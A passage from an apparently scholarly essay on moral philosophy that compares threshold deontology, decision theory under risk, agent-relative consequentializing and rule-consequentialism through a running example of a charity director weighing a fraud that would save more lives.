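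Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that the threshold view avoids this problem if constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk that you will kill him while he is innocent, and that risk is 4 per cent whether or not you also shoot the other man. Neither skier faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so the threshold cannot be applied to it on anyone's behalf.

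Tarsney's preferred solution is to judge each choice separately. He thinks deontologists should do this anyway, because they forbid a person to tell one lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If the two shots are separate choices, the pair has no further moral status of its own, even if you could hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney illustrates this with three buttons. The first tells a friend a white lie about his haircut, the second steals $1,000 from a large corporation for GiveDirectly (a charity that gives cash to poor people), and the third does both. Someone who presses the third button moves a finger once but still makes two choices. If you can only shoot both skiers together or neither, however, you face a single choice with a 7.84 per cent risk. Tarsney has to forbid it, though he would allow the same bullet if you could also have shot the men one at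 a time. He admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

His defence is that absolutists will have to accept something of the kind whatever position they take. Suppose a person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten people. Then presumably a thousand agents may each do so, with different strangers and different groups of ten, and so may a single agent on a thousand occasions. It seems she may then also take all thousand risks at once, by pressing one button. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent, and the expected number of innocent deaths is ten. Next, suppose the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die. Finally, suppose she knows their names. She is now killing ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist forbids.

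An absolutist has to stop permitting the act somewhere in this series. Tarsney would stop where the thousand choices become one. The view about individual objections seems to allow that step and the next, since each stranger still faces a risk of 1 per cent. It seems to forbid the act only once the names are known and ten people face certain death. That has some appeal as an account of what a victim can complain about, but it also means that the agent may kill the ten if she avoids finding out who they are.

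A threshold deontologist about lives need not stop at all and can accept the conclusion, since 10,000 lives against ten is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But she has to decide how to count lives when one decision involves several breaches. Suppose Ana can defraud two charities. Each charity would use the money to save 10 people, but Ana would use it to save 60. Each fraud has a surplus of 50 lives, so the fixed test, which requires 100, forbids either one alone. If Ana can add the surpluses together, the test permits committing both. To prevent this, the test must require 100 extra lives for each breach, not for each decision.

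### Where a probability threshold could come from

A limit of 5 per cent looks as arbitrary as a surplus of 100 lives. Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a very weak principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates because both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2.

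Suppose I have tickets for a big game this afternoon, but I may have promised to help a friend paint her house. I can't remember whether I did, and I can't reach her. If I made no promise, the game is worth 20 to me and painting is worth 5. To represent an absolute duty, suppose also that keeping a promise is worth more than any ordinary good and breaking it is worse than any ordinary evil. If the chance that I promised is 0.5, painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 0.5 chance of that. Each option has a 0.5 chance of being worth at least 20, but only painting could have the higher value of a kept promise, so painting dominates. If the chance that I promised drops to 0.49, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance.

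The limit of one half thus comes from the structure of the problem rather than from anyone's choice. Unfortunately, it is the same for a white lie as for a killing. A judge could sentence a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent without violating this principle. Tarsney regards the result as a minimum that deontologists may supplement with stricter rules. He also recognises that letting the limit depend on the seriousness of the breach moves them towards multiplying seriousness by probability, and he thinks such a view loses much of what made it deontological.

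### Lazar's decision theory for deontologists

Lazar makes that move deliberately. Standard decision theory tells the agent to choose the act with the highest probability-weighted total, as in Parfit's choice of roads. Deontologists have distrusted it, partly because its usual justification is that people who follow it do better in the long run, and a constraint is precisely a refusal to let such gains justify any means. Lazar gives up that justification. He keeps two ideas, that we can rank the reasons for and against an act by strength, and that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies. (He adds that engineers already build artificial agents on decision theory, so that without a deontological version the AI agents of the future "will all be consequentialists".)

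Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutists could give guidance about risky acts if they ignored small probabilities, but there is a good argument against doing so. Suppose a firefighter may disregard any possibility with a probability below 1 per cent. She is planning a controlled burn, which bad weather would turn into a catastrophe. If she divides "bad weather" finely enough, for example by wind direction, wind speed and temperature, each possibility falls below 1 per cent and she may disregard them all. But whether she may light the fire should not depend on how finely she divides the possibilities.

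Proportional weighing removes the conflict in the skiers case. If each shot has a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent man and saves ten people, two shots double both the expected wrong and the expected good. If one shot is justified, so are both, unless something else changes. The constraint survives because the agent gives special weight to killings she commits herself, as she does to her own child's needs. The same weights could be used to rank outcomes, though Lazar thinks deontologists can simply speak of how strongly reasons support each act.

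Lazar does reject the rule that one must always choose the act with the highest total. In his example, I may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two. If one trolley threatens ten people and another threatens my son, and I can stop only one, I may save my son. But I may not save him by diverting a trolley towards two people. On a single scale these judgements are inconsistent, because if saving ten outweighs killing two, and saving my son outweighs saving ten, then saving my son should outweigh killing two. Lazar therefore distinguishes a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. In one of his rules, an act with a lower total is still permissible if every better act would either demand an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only for her. Another rule lets a reason justify an act without requiring it even when the sacrifice is small. On that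 rule Ana might be free to take the money or leave it at n = 200, which would explain Moore's "perhaps".

Weighing by probability can also permit a wrong that will probably achieve nothing, which is uncomfortable. Suppose Ana's project has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number saved is 10,000, so she passes all three tests, yet there is a 99 per cent chance that she will defraud the other charity for nothing. In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar distinguishes two approaches that give different answers here. An agent can start from the strength of the reasons in each possible situation, as in the calculation above, or from the verdict in each, asking how likely the act is to be objectively wrong.

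The simplest version of the second approach, which tells people to minimise the chance of acting wrongly, cannot be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case by Frank Jackson in which a physician can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will probably relieve it. One of the other two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first, even though it is certain not to be the best treatment and each of the others has an even chance of being the best. So the strength of the reasons has to count. Lazar can still soften the result in Ana's case. He believes that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely the victim was to be innocent, because the killer showed greater disrespect. Someone could similarly count a fraud as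 worse if it will almost certainly help nobody, and demand more expected good to justify it.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to multiplying the wrongness of killing by its probability. He argues that this procedure suits someone who wants as much of some value as possible, such as an investor, but that deontological rules do not set such a goal. He still grants that risk matters. A driver taking food to a famine may not cross farmland where children often run about unseen, but she should cross it in the harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away. On his view, deontological rules apply to intentional acts, and a change in the risk changes which act the driver performs. This fits the way people talk about recklessness. It is less helpful to Ana, who needs to know how much a better chance of saving more people should count, because she can learn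 from it only the direction in which it should count.

### How much difference constraints make in practice

Some utilitarians believe that disputes like these matter little outside philosophy. They argue that the most effective ways to improve the world violate nobody's rights. Utilitarians also favour honesty and respect for rights because societies go better with them, so they and believers in constraints should recommend much the same things.

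This is true of a large class of decisions. Someone who chooses a charity for her own savings, or a career in which to help people, breaks no constraint whichever option she picks. If one charity saves 50 people with her gift and another saves 10, a utilitarian and a believer in absolute side constraints can both urge her to prefer the first. (Deontologists who refuse to add up benefits to different people are another matter, since they may deny that the larger number counts for more at all.)

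When the options do include a breach, the threshold determines how many additional lives Ana can forgo by refusing to commit a single fraud. Under the fixed surplus, she never forgoes more than 99. Under the ratio test, she can forgo just under four times the number the other charity would save, which is at most 39 lives when v = 10 but 39,999 when v = 10,000. An absolute ban has no maximum. Small losses can also add up. If an employee could divert 5,000 small sums and save one life with each, the fixed surplus would forbid every diversion and 5,000 people would die, even though it would permit one large diversion that saved the same 5,000.

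A utilitarian may reply that fraud rarely does more good than harm once the risk of discovery is included, which narrows the disagreement but does not remove it. Suppose a fraud has a 70 per cent chance of saving 900 additional people and a 30 per cent chance of being exposed, which would lead to 2,000 deaths through lost donations. The expected gain is 630 − 600 = 30 lives. Someone who counts only lives must approve, but the fixed-surplus rule still forbids the fraud. If success would save 10,000 additional people, the expected gain is 7,000 − 600 = 6,400 lives. The fixed-surplus rule now permits the fraud, and only the absolutist refuses. Large gains through fraud are therefore strong counterexamples to the claim if the constraint is absolute. If the constraint has a fixed threshold, the counterexamples are smaller gains, which are individually less dramatic but probably more common.

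These figures assume that the agent has estimated the gains correctly, but the person making the estimate often wants the money. If Ana would actually save only 9 people, a director who counts only lives will wrongly take the money as soon as she overestimates the number by two. Under the fixed surplus, she would have to overestimate it by 101. A threshold therefore spares her a precise calculation in most cases, because she only needs to know that she is far below it. It protects much less against someone who can persuade herself that she will save a million people.

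## Ranking outcomes from the agent's own position

Zamir and Medina's thresholds allow a constraint to be overridden when enough lives are at stake, but an act must meet them in addition to having good results. An act-consequentialist wants the ranking of outcomes alone to determine which acts are right. The shared penalty of five lives for every deception could not produce a constraint. But if Ana may rank outcomes differently from other people, her ranking can give her own deceptions more weight than other people's.

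Philosophers say that a theory has been "consequentialized" when outcomes are ranked so that act-consequentialism gives the same verdicts as that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a view on which acts are right if they accord with God's will, and God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentializer ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which the agent breaks one. Act-consequentialism then forbids the same lies and murders, but it explains why they are wrong by the ranking of outcomes rather than by God's will.

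### Building a ranking for Ana

Ana builds the ranking in three steps. First, she counts her own act as part of the outcome. Second, she treats deceptions as making outcomes worse. G. E. Moore prepared the way for this second step in 1903 by arguing that pleasure is not the only intrinsic good, and by 1948 A. C. Ewing was describing promise-breaking as intrinsically bad. The first two steps produce only the shared penalty. Third, Ana gives her own deceptions more weight than other people's.

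The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described rankings of this last kind in articles of 1982 and 1983. Regan explains in *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) that some moralities require each agent to maximise a function that scores states of affairs. Such a morality is evaluator-neutral if everyone gets the same function and evaluator-relative if different agents get different ones. For example, it would be evaluator-relative if it required Jones to give extra weight to the welfare of Jones's children, and Smith to the welfare of Smith's. In the 1982 article, Sen explored evaluator-relative theories with evident interest but did not recommend one. Portmore defended one at length in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011).

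The usual reason for the third step is that people have a special responsibility for their own conduct. That idea supported too little for a side constraint, but the finite extra weight it does support is all that a ranking needs. With invented numbers, Ana's could be:

value for Ana = lives saved − 40 × her deceptions − 1 × others' deceptions

In the minimising variant, no lives depend on her choice. If she deceives her donor, the outcome scores −40. If she refuses and the two other directors deceive theirs, it scores −2, so she ought to refuse. In the two-charities case, leaving the money alone scores 10 and taking it by fraud scores n − 40. At n = 11, taking it scores −29 and is wrong. At n = 50 the options tie, so she may choose either. Above 50 she ought to take the money. At n = 1,000,000, for example, taking it scores 999,960.

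So an act-consequentialist can have a constraint in the strict sense that also responds to scale. The constraint gives way when breaking it would prevent enough deceptions, so Ana ought to deceive her donor if that would stop more than 40 other directors from deceiving people. A consequentializer who wants an absolute constraint can rank every outcome in which Ana deceives someone below every outcome in which she doesn't. With finite weights, as with a threshold, Ana needs only a rough idea of n unless it is close to 50.

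### What it means for an outcome to be better "for Ana"

Everyone ranks outcomes by the same formula, applied from their own position. For a bystander who deceives nobody whatever happens, each director's deception subtracts 1, so the outcome scores −2 if Ana refuses to deceive and −1 if she deceives. The odd result is that the bystander ought to hope that Ana deceives, even though Ana ought not to.

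Regan thought that results like this leave the theory unable to explain why acts are right. Suppose Jones judges that Smith acted rightly but produced inferior consequences. Jones can add that they were the best from Smith's point of view. But if Jones takes his own evaluation to be simply correct, he must think Smith's evaluation is mistaken, so he can't use it to explain why Smith really acted rightly. He could call the consequences "good" in the sense that Smith was supposed to produce them, but then their goodness doesn't explain why producing them was right. Regan doubted that Sen meant evaluations in this sense. He considered two other interpretations and argued that neither lets goodness explain rightness.

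Sen had used an analogy to show that evaluations can be both relative and objective. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and neither judgement is a matter of taste or illusion. Regan answered that the two viewers judge differently because they receive different patterns of light. When Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg, there is no counterpart to the light, because Jones and Smith are thinking about the same broken leg. How it "looks" from Jones's moral position can only be his judgement of how bad it is.

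Regan's best attempt to make sense of Sen's idea was that Jones ought to care more about Tommy's leg than Smith does. He thought this was a rather different idea and did not pursue it, but later consequentializers adopted it. On their view, one outcome outranks another for Ana if she ought to prefer it. This makes the ranking much less mysterious. Jamie Dreier, another defender of consequentializing, finds it plausible that I should prefer my children's safety to that of your children and that you should prefer the reverse, and we can understand this claim without a special kind of goodness. Jones can also now explain that Smith acted rightly because Smith ought to prefer the outcome of that act, even though Jones prefers another outcome himself, as he should. However, this view gives up the simple thought that right acts make things go best, and whether what remains should be called "consequentialism"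 is a separate question.

In *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) offers a bolder defence that keeps the talk of value. He argues that ordinary morality already links moral value to rules that require people to maximise something, and that it accepts some agent-relative rules of this sort. A parent's duty to see that her own children fare as well as possible might be an example. If he is right, common sense was already committed to agent-relative value, and philosophers did not invent it to save a theory.

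Another possibility is a more discriminating ranking that everyone shares. Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have discussed views of this kind about killing. Applied to deception, such a ranking could assign a penalty of 40 to any deception committed to prevent other deceptions, and a penalty of 1 to the rest. Ana's deception would then score −40 for everybody and her refusal −2, so the bystander would no longer hope that she acts wrongly. But the same problem arises when the deceptions to be prevented are themselves of the heavily penalized kind. Suppose two directors are each about to deceive a donor to stop two ordinary deceptions, and Ana can stop both directors by deceiving a donor herself. If she refuses, the outcome scores −80. If she goes ahead, it scores −40 for her deception and −4 for the four ordinary ones that nobody now prevents, a total of −44, so on the shared ranking she should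 deceive.

### One deception now or two later

The personal formula has a similar gap. Suppose that unless Ana files one false report today, she will file two equally serious ones next year. Filing today's report scores −40 and refusing scores −80, so under the formula she ought to file it. Ana may not deceive her donor to reduce other people's deceptions, but she may do so to reduce her own. Deontologists, as Tarsney described them, would forbid both.

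Portmore replies to many such cases in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* (2022). If Ana can refuse both today and next year, her best course is to file no false reports, which scores 0. That course includes refusing today, so she ought to refuse today. This reply assumes that she should be guided by the best she can do over time, even if she knows she won't do it. If she could not avoid filing next year's reports, filing them would be less free than filing today's and probably less wrong, so the case would no longer compare equivalent acts. Portmore thinks it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to describe a case that avoids both replies.

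Not every consequentialist will accept the assumption about Ana's best course, because it can lead to a bad result. If Ana refuses today and then files both reports, as she predicted, two donors will have paid for her optimism. Those who judge each act by what would actually follow from it need a different repair, which is to give the heavy weight only to the act that Ana is now deciding on:

value for Ana now = lives saved − 40 × her deception now − 1 × all other deceptions

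Her own deceptions at other times now count no more than a stranger's. The table compares this ranking with the earlier two.

| Ranking | One deception now prevents two by others | One deception now prevents two of Ana's own later |
|---|---|---|
| Every deception counts −5 | Deceive (−5 against −10) | Deceive (−5 against −10) |
| Ana's count −40, others' −1 | Refuse (−40 against −2) | Deceive (−40 against −80) |
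| Ana's present one counts −40, all others −1 | Refuse (−40 against −2) | Refuse (−40 against −2) |

Hammerton distinguishes agent-relative from agent-neutral theories and, similarly, moment-relative from moment-neutral ones. The original formula, "Minimise your own deceptions over your life", is agent-relative but moment-neutral, because it gives Ana and Bert different aims and gives Ana the same aim every day. The repaired formula, "Do not deceive anyone now", is also moment-relative, because it gives her a different aim each time she acts.

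With a moment-relative ranking, Ana judges her own past acts much as a bystander would. If she refuses today and files the two reports next year, then by the following year she will score what she did at −2 and the alternative at −1. She will wish that she had filed the report today, although she was right to refuse.

The repair seems ad hoc, because the heavy weight was supposed to reflect Ana's responsibility for her own conduct, and she will be just as responsible for next year's false reports as for today's. She can influence next year's reports now, just as she can influence what the other directors do, and this creates the problem. So the fact that she can decide only on today's report today does not justify giving it more weight. The donor's complaint gives a better reason. He can object that Ana is using him to improve her own future record, and this objection is no weaker than the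 objection that she is using him to improve someone else's. If the weight comes from what she would be doing to him, it makes sense to attach it to the present act. But the weight then no longer comes from her responsibility, which was the consequentializer's stated reason for it.

Promises seem to call for the opposite treatment. In one of the stories by Lopez and colleagues, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house during the same week, and finds that he can help either Mark or both of the others. Intuitively, he should break his promise to Mark and help the other two. Suppose Mark moves on Monday and the others later in the week. On Monday, the repaired formula scores breaking the promise to Mark at −40 and breaking both of the other promises at −2, which implies that Joe should help Mark. The formula that is relative only to agents scores these options at −40 and −80,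 which fits the intuition.

The case is also awkward for deontologists, who Hammerton argues face a trilemma. When they spell out their constraints for cases that involve both agents and moments, their theory either is a form of agent-relative consequentialism, fails to single out an act where common sense does, or includes a counterintuitive principle against aggregation. Joe's week suggests how each problem could arise. If his duty is to break as few of his own promises as possible, he has something to minimise. If both options are forbidden, he gets no guidance. If two broken promises are no worse than one, the theory rejects aggregation. A deontologist could perhaps reply that counting is harmless when some breach is unavoidable, since nobody is then breaking one promise merely as a means of keeping others. That would treat Joe's case differently from Ana's, since she could refuse today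 without breaching anything.

### Where the weights come from

The weight of 40 was invented, but the encyclopedia describes two ways of finding a real one. The Footian Procedure, named after Philippa Foot, derives the ranking from the target theory's verdicts. It ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. If the target theory permits Ana to take the money only with a surplus of 100 lives, the procedure gives her deception a weight of 100. If the theory forbids her ever to take it, every outcome with the deception ranks below every outcome without it.

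This guarantees agreement wherever a suitable ranking exists, but it gives no new reason to accept the verdicts. Someone who wonders why Ana should refuse at n = 11 is told that refusing has the higher-ranked outcome, and that this outcome ranks higher because she should refuse. Nozick called such manoeuvres gimmicky. The charge doesn't trouble people who want the ranking only as a tool, which is how Lazar used it for his deontological decision theory in a 2017 article.

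Anyone who believes that the ranking explains why acts are right needs the Coherentist Procedure. It holds fixed only the principle that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. We can then revise our judgements about what people ought to prefer and what they ought to do in light of each other until they fit. Suppose the target theory requires me to turn my daughter in to the police, but it seems to me that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. I must give up one of these judgements, and it may be the judgement that I should turn her in, so the resulting theory may differ from the target theory in places.

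The procedure works only if people have some grasp of what they ought to prefer apart from what they ought to do. Sometimes they clearly do. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, I ought to prefer that he save the group with my child in it, even if he ought to save the other because it is somewhat larger. But there my preference is about someone else's act. When Ana considers her own fraud, the two are harder to separate, because "I ought to prefer that I not deceive them, though more people will die" may just be another way of saying "I ought not to deceive them".

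A different case may help to separate them. Suppose Ana wakes in hospital with no memory of the past year. Either she filed the false report and 30 people are alive, or she left the money alone and 10 are. If her own deceptions always count as 40, she should hope for the second outcome, which scores 10, over the first, which scores −10. Yet she might reasonably hope for the first and still be ashamed of herself. That hope fits the repaired formula, which counts a past deception as 1 and so scores the outcomes 29 and 10. The case therefore gives some independent support to moment-relativity. But if Ana's strong preference against deceiving appears only when she is deciding what to do, it looks suspiciously like her verdict about what to do.

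### Respect for persons as the source of the ranking

Portmore tries to give the preferences a deeper basis in a theory he calls Kantsequentialism, which combines an agent-relative act-consequentialism with a broadly Kantian view of value. It begins with the claim that persons are valuable in themselves because they can use reason to set and pursue their own ends. We should respond to this value by respecting the people who exist, not by creating as many people as possible. From the duty to respect people, Portmore derives a duty to adopt the end of never treating anyone as a mere means, and he gives this end priority over most others. An agent's ends determine which prospects she ought to prefer. The theory ranks prospects rather than outcomes because the results of an act may be uncertain. An act is permissible if she ought not to prefer the prospect of any alternative to its own.

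On Portmore's account, I treat someone as a mere means if I use him for some end without his free and informed consent, and he could reasonably refuse that consent. He can reasonably refuse if he threatens nobody and has at least as much at stake as any other individual. I treat Juan as a mere means if I give him a severe headache to spare others mild ones, however many others there are, but not if I do it to save several people from being killed, because each of them has far more to lose than he has.

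Ana's minimising variant fits this account well. Her donor threatens nobody and would lose as much as each of the other two donors, so he could reasonably refuse, and she would be treating him as a mere means. The two-charities case is less clear. The officials who act on her false report have much less at stake than someone who will die without the money. The ten people whom the other charity would save have their lives at stake, but she isn't using them, since her plan would work just as well if they did not exist. Portmore offers his test only as one sufficient ground for refusing, so the officials may have other grounds. Still, the restriction doesn't clearly rule out the fraud even at n = 11, the case that first made constraints attractive.

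The latest version of the theory gives everyone four obligatory ends: not to show a lack of respect for anyone's status as a person, to promote the impersonal good, to be partial to those with whom one has special relationships, and to avoid the risk of disaster. Ana could fail to respect the officials by manipulating them, even if none of them could reasonably object to the transfer itself. She must weigh this against the additional lives, which count towards the impersonal good. The result depends on how much weight respect has, and the number 40 was a stipulated value for that weight.

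Portmore gives rough weights for murder. He thinks that a person ought to murder someone now if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of murders by others or dozens of future murders by herself. A future murder of her own counts for more than a stranger's but much less than the one she is considering, which puts his view somewhere between the original formula and the repaired one. These weights are hard to reconcile with his remark, about a different case, that the end of treating as few people as possible as mere means is neutral between times. A time-neutral end would presumably favour one murder now over two later, if those were her only options. Portmore also agrees that Joe should break one promise to keep two. Murder and promise-breaking may well call for different weights, but the duty of respect does not yet explain why a person's own future breaches should count so differently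 in the two cases.

### Clean hands

The earlier suspicion that Ana's refusal might be self-indulgent applies especially to this theory, because the theory explains her duty by what she ought to prefer. Christopher Howard argues that the reason not to kill one person to save five lies in the value of the potential victim, and therefore cannot derive from the agent's preferences about outcomes. Portmore replies that the reason can derive from a preference the agent ought to have, which can itself derive from the victim's value.

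He uses a case adapted from Emet to show that the preference isn't for keeping one's own moral record clean. You have given Valentino two cubic centimetres of a slow poison, and one is enough to kill. Yasmin has given one each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then receive two cubic centimetres of antidote, and each person needs as much antidote as he received poison. You can save Valentino and avoid becoming a murderer, or you can save Yasmin's two victims. Someone who cared about her own moral record would save Valentino. Kantsequentialism can tell you to save the other two, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and you can't change that now.

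The same point answers a case by Kamm. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth person and places the body over the bomb. If he aimed to minimise his own killings, he should apparently shoot, and Kamm infers that the constraint must rest on the victim and not on the agent. Portmore replies that the man has already treated the five as mere means by planting the bomb, but has not yet done this to the sixth person, so he ought not to shoot. This is a good answer to the case as Kamm describes it. However, it depends on how the man is treating each victim and not on how many deaths he will have caused, which is close to what Kamm wanted.

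Portmore thinks that Joe's promises, by contrast, support a rationale based on the agent. If a promise protected Mark the way inviolability is supposed to protect a victim, it would be wrong for Joe to break it to keep two others. One could reply that promises are special duties with their own rationale. Portmore objects that the line between special and general duties is unclear. If I lock you in a room without water and you die, have I broken the general duty not to kill, or a special duty to provide for someone I have made dependent on me? He also thinks a single rationale would be more satisfying. That is a fair preference, but his own theory now cites both the victim's value and the agent's responsibility, and the two can support different conclusions, as they did about Ana's later deceptions.

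### The case against side constraints

Portmore claims that his view has three advantages over side constraints, starting with simplicity. Believers in side constraints already think that people should have ends such as saving lives and keeping promises. Otherwise they could not explain why someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to save a life should still regret it, or why we should save a life when no constraint is involved. If suitably weighted ends can deliver all the plausible verdicts, the constraints are unnecessary. A defender can avoid absolutism by writing exceptions into the constraint, but the exceptions multiply. Portmore imagines a constraint that forbids taking a chance p of murdering someone unless the act saves at least p × 1,000 lives. Paola can spin a wheel that will certainly save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing Aditya, who threatens nobody. The constraint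 forbids her to spin it because she would save one person fewer than the required 500. Applying such a rule already involves weighing risks against lives, even though its defender calls it a prohibition.

Portmore argues that side constraints also do badly when there is no fact about whether an act would breach one. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Lupe was too drunk last night to make a genuine promise to vote for a certain candidate. If she votes for somebody better, it is indeterminate whether she breaks a promise, so under a side constraint it is also indeterminate whether she acts wrongly. Portmore thinks a moral theory should not leave her in that position. On his view, she ought to have the end that it be definitely true that she has broken no promise. Weighing this end against the benefit of electing the better candidate then gives a definite verdict, but only if the weights are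 definite. As the discussion of thresholds showed, there is good reason to doubt that a fraud becomes permissible at an exact number of lives, and weights for promises and elections are unlikely to be any more exact.

His remaining argument is that whenever people act intentionally, they try to make the world go a certain way, even if they only want it to contain the act itself, as when someone runs just to run. So a person ought to choose the act that best achieves the ends she ought to have. Ana's refusal would be hard to understand if her only proper end were to minimise deceptions. But if she also has a weightier end of not using her donor, refusing best achieves the ends she ought to have, and the air of paradox that Scheffler noticed disappears.

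Only this last argument favours a ranking over an ordinary threshold view. A threshold deontologist in the tradition of Ross also weighs considerations against each other, and Portmore grants that this weighing can be described in terms of either reasons or ends. The 2022 article takes no position on such theories. *Kantsequentialism and Agent-Centered Restrictions* (ANU School of Philosophy, 2025), an announcement of a talk on a chapter of Portmore's forthcoming book, adds the claims that consequentialists accommodate constraints better than Ross does and that Kantsequentialists do so better than other act-consequentialists.

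In a review of Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Hurley writes that Portmore already treated a conception of practical reason, not a theory of value, as the core of consequentialism. Elsewhere, Hurley denies that this conception is compelling. A deontologist can agree that Ana acts for an end when she refuses, namely not cheating anybody, but may think she has this end because cheating them would be wrong. W. D. Ross similarly held that broken promises are bad because breaking them is wrong. Portmore holds that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes, so for him the explanation runs in the opposite direction. The formula can't settle which explanation is right, because it assigns Ana's deception a weight of 40 on either view.

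## Rules chosen once by their consequences

Ana ranked outcomes with a formula that gave her own deception an invented weight of 40. Rule-consequentialists reach similar verdicts without such a weight. They compare moral codes by the good each would do if people generally accepted it, then judge single acts by the best code. Ana therefore has to show only that the best code forbids the fraud, not that refusing has the best outcome.

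### The code

Brad Hooker defended rule-consequentialism in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes Hooker's full 2005 formulation, which says that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose internalisation by the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation has the greatest expected value. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off. People who have internalised a code want to follow its rules, and they tend to feel guilty when they break them and to blame others who do.

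Early rule-consequentialists counted only the results of people following the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, this approach leaves out other effects of accepting a rule, such as reassurance and deterrence, and also the effort and resources needed to teach it. Suppose a simple code would be worth 100 once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code would be worth 105. If the burden of teaching subtracts 1 from the simple code's value and 7 from the demanding one's, the simple code has the higher net value, 99 to 98.

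Hooker imagines teaching the code to children who have not yet learned any other. If he counted the difficulty of changing adults' minds, sexists' resistance to persuasion would count in favour of sexist rules, and the best code for Mississippi in the 1960s might differ from the best code for Michigan. Critics ask who would teach the children. If the teachers already accept the ideal code, it is unclear how they came to accept it. If they don't, the conflict with their own beliefs adds a difficulty that the theory was meant to exclude.

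The words "overwhelming majority" allow for people who reject the code or ignore it. If everyone obeyed, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and do no good, so the best code would have none. Hooker suggests about 90 per cent, which is close enough to 100 to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole society but still leaves many wrongdoers for the rules to deal with.

### Why the code forbids Ana's fraud

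Such a code would include rules against attacking innocent people, stealing, breaking promises and lying, because a society that publicly accepts these rules is likely to contain more good than one that doesn't. It would also include duties to help others and especially to look after family and friends.

Nobody will ever discover Ana's fraud, so it can't damage anyone's trust. This matters to an act-consequentialist, but a rule-consequentialist asks what would happen if most people accepted a rule that permitted it. Suppose most directors thought it right to file a false report whenever it would stay secret and save one more life. People would know that directors thought this way even if they never detected a particular fraud. Charities would have to audit one another's reports and guard their accounts, using money that could have saved lives, and directors who overrated their own projects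 would move funds to worse ones. (The economist John Harsanyi also gave such expectations a central place in his utilitarianism.)

The same reasoning supports a constraint in the strict sense. Under a rule to minimise deceptions, Ana would have to deceive her donor whenever that would stop two other directors from deceiving theirs. Her donors could not rely on her even if she always followed this rule, and anyone could get her to lie by arranging for two other people to lie if she didn't. A plain rule against deceiving people avoids both problems.

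In *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, Woodard (2022) counts this way of explaining constraints as an advantage over views like Portmore's. Those views require agent-relative claims about value that he finds highly implausible, and rule-consequentialists don't need them.

Most act-consequentialists also recommend rules against fraud, as an aid to choosing well. Hooker (2018), in *Moral theory and its role in everyday moral thought and action*, explains how their theory still differs from rule-consequentialism. On traditional act-consequentialism, if Ana's fraud is wrong, the full explanation is that another act would have produced more value. Its being a fraud does not itself count against it. On rule-consequentialism, it is wrong because the best code includes a rule against fraud, so the explanation includes the fact that it was a fraud, which an ordinary person would also mention. This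 also means that at n = 11 Ana needs no calculation and only has to recognise that her report would be false and that one extra life does not make the case exceptional.

### Where a disaster begins

A person who kept to that rule at n = 1,000,000 would face the old charge of "rule-worship", or sticking to rules even when the result is obviously disastrous. Rule-consequentialists reply that the best code also contains a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so. A code with this rule would do more good than one without it, so the exception is justified in the same way as the prohibitions. Ana therefore ought to take the money when n is 1,000,000.

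What counts as a disaster depends on which rule someone would have to break to prevent it. Hooker thinks that a small disaster justifies breaking a small promise, a larger one justifies stealing, and only a much larger one justifies seriously injuring an innocent person. Woollard shows why a single standard would not work. If one death always counted as a disaster, it would be permissible to cut off one person's legs to save another's life, but if one death never did, it would be wrong to break a promise to save a life.

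The rule also needs careful wording to avoid the wrong verdict at n = 11. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, say that when every option is a disaster, the rule requires people to prevent the bigger one. Ten people die if Ana takes the money and eleven die if she leaves it. If ten deaths are a disaster, the rule seems to require the fraud for the sake of one life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this result by applying the rule only where the options have a "very much larger difference" in expected value. On that reading, the relevant number is the surplus, n − 10, not the total number of people who would die.

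The size of the required surplus still needs explaining. Leonard Kahn proposed in 2013 that a situation is a disaster if and only if letting everyone break the rules to prevent it, when there is no other way, would have better consequences than not letting them. The table applies this idea to three possible limits on fraud between charities, using invented figures for lives lost over a generation.

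| Extra lives needed to justify a fraud | Lost through mistaken frauds and weaker trust | Lost because directors refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
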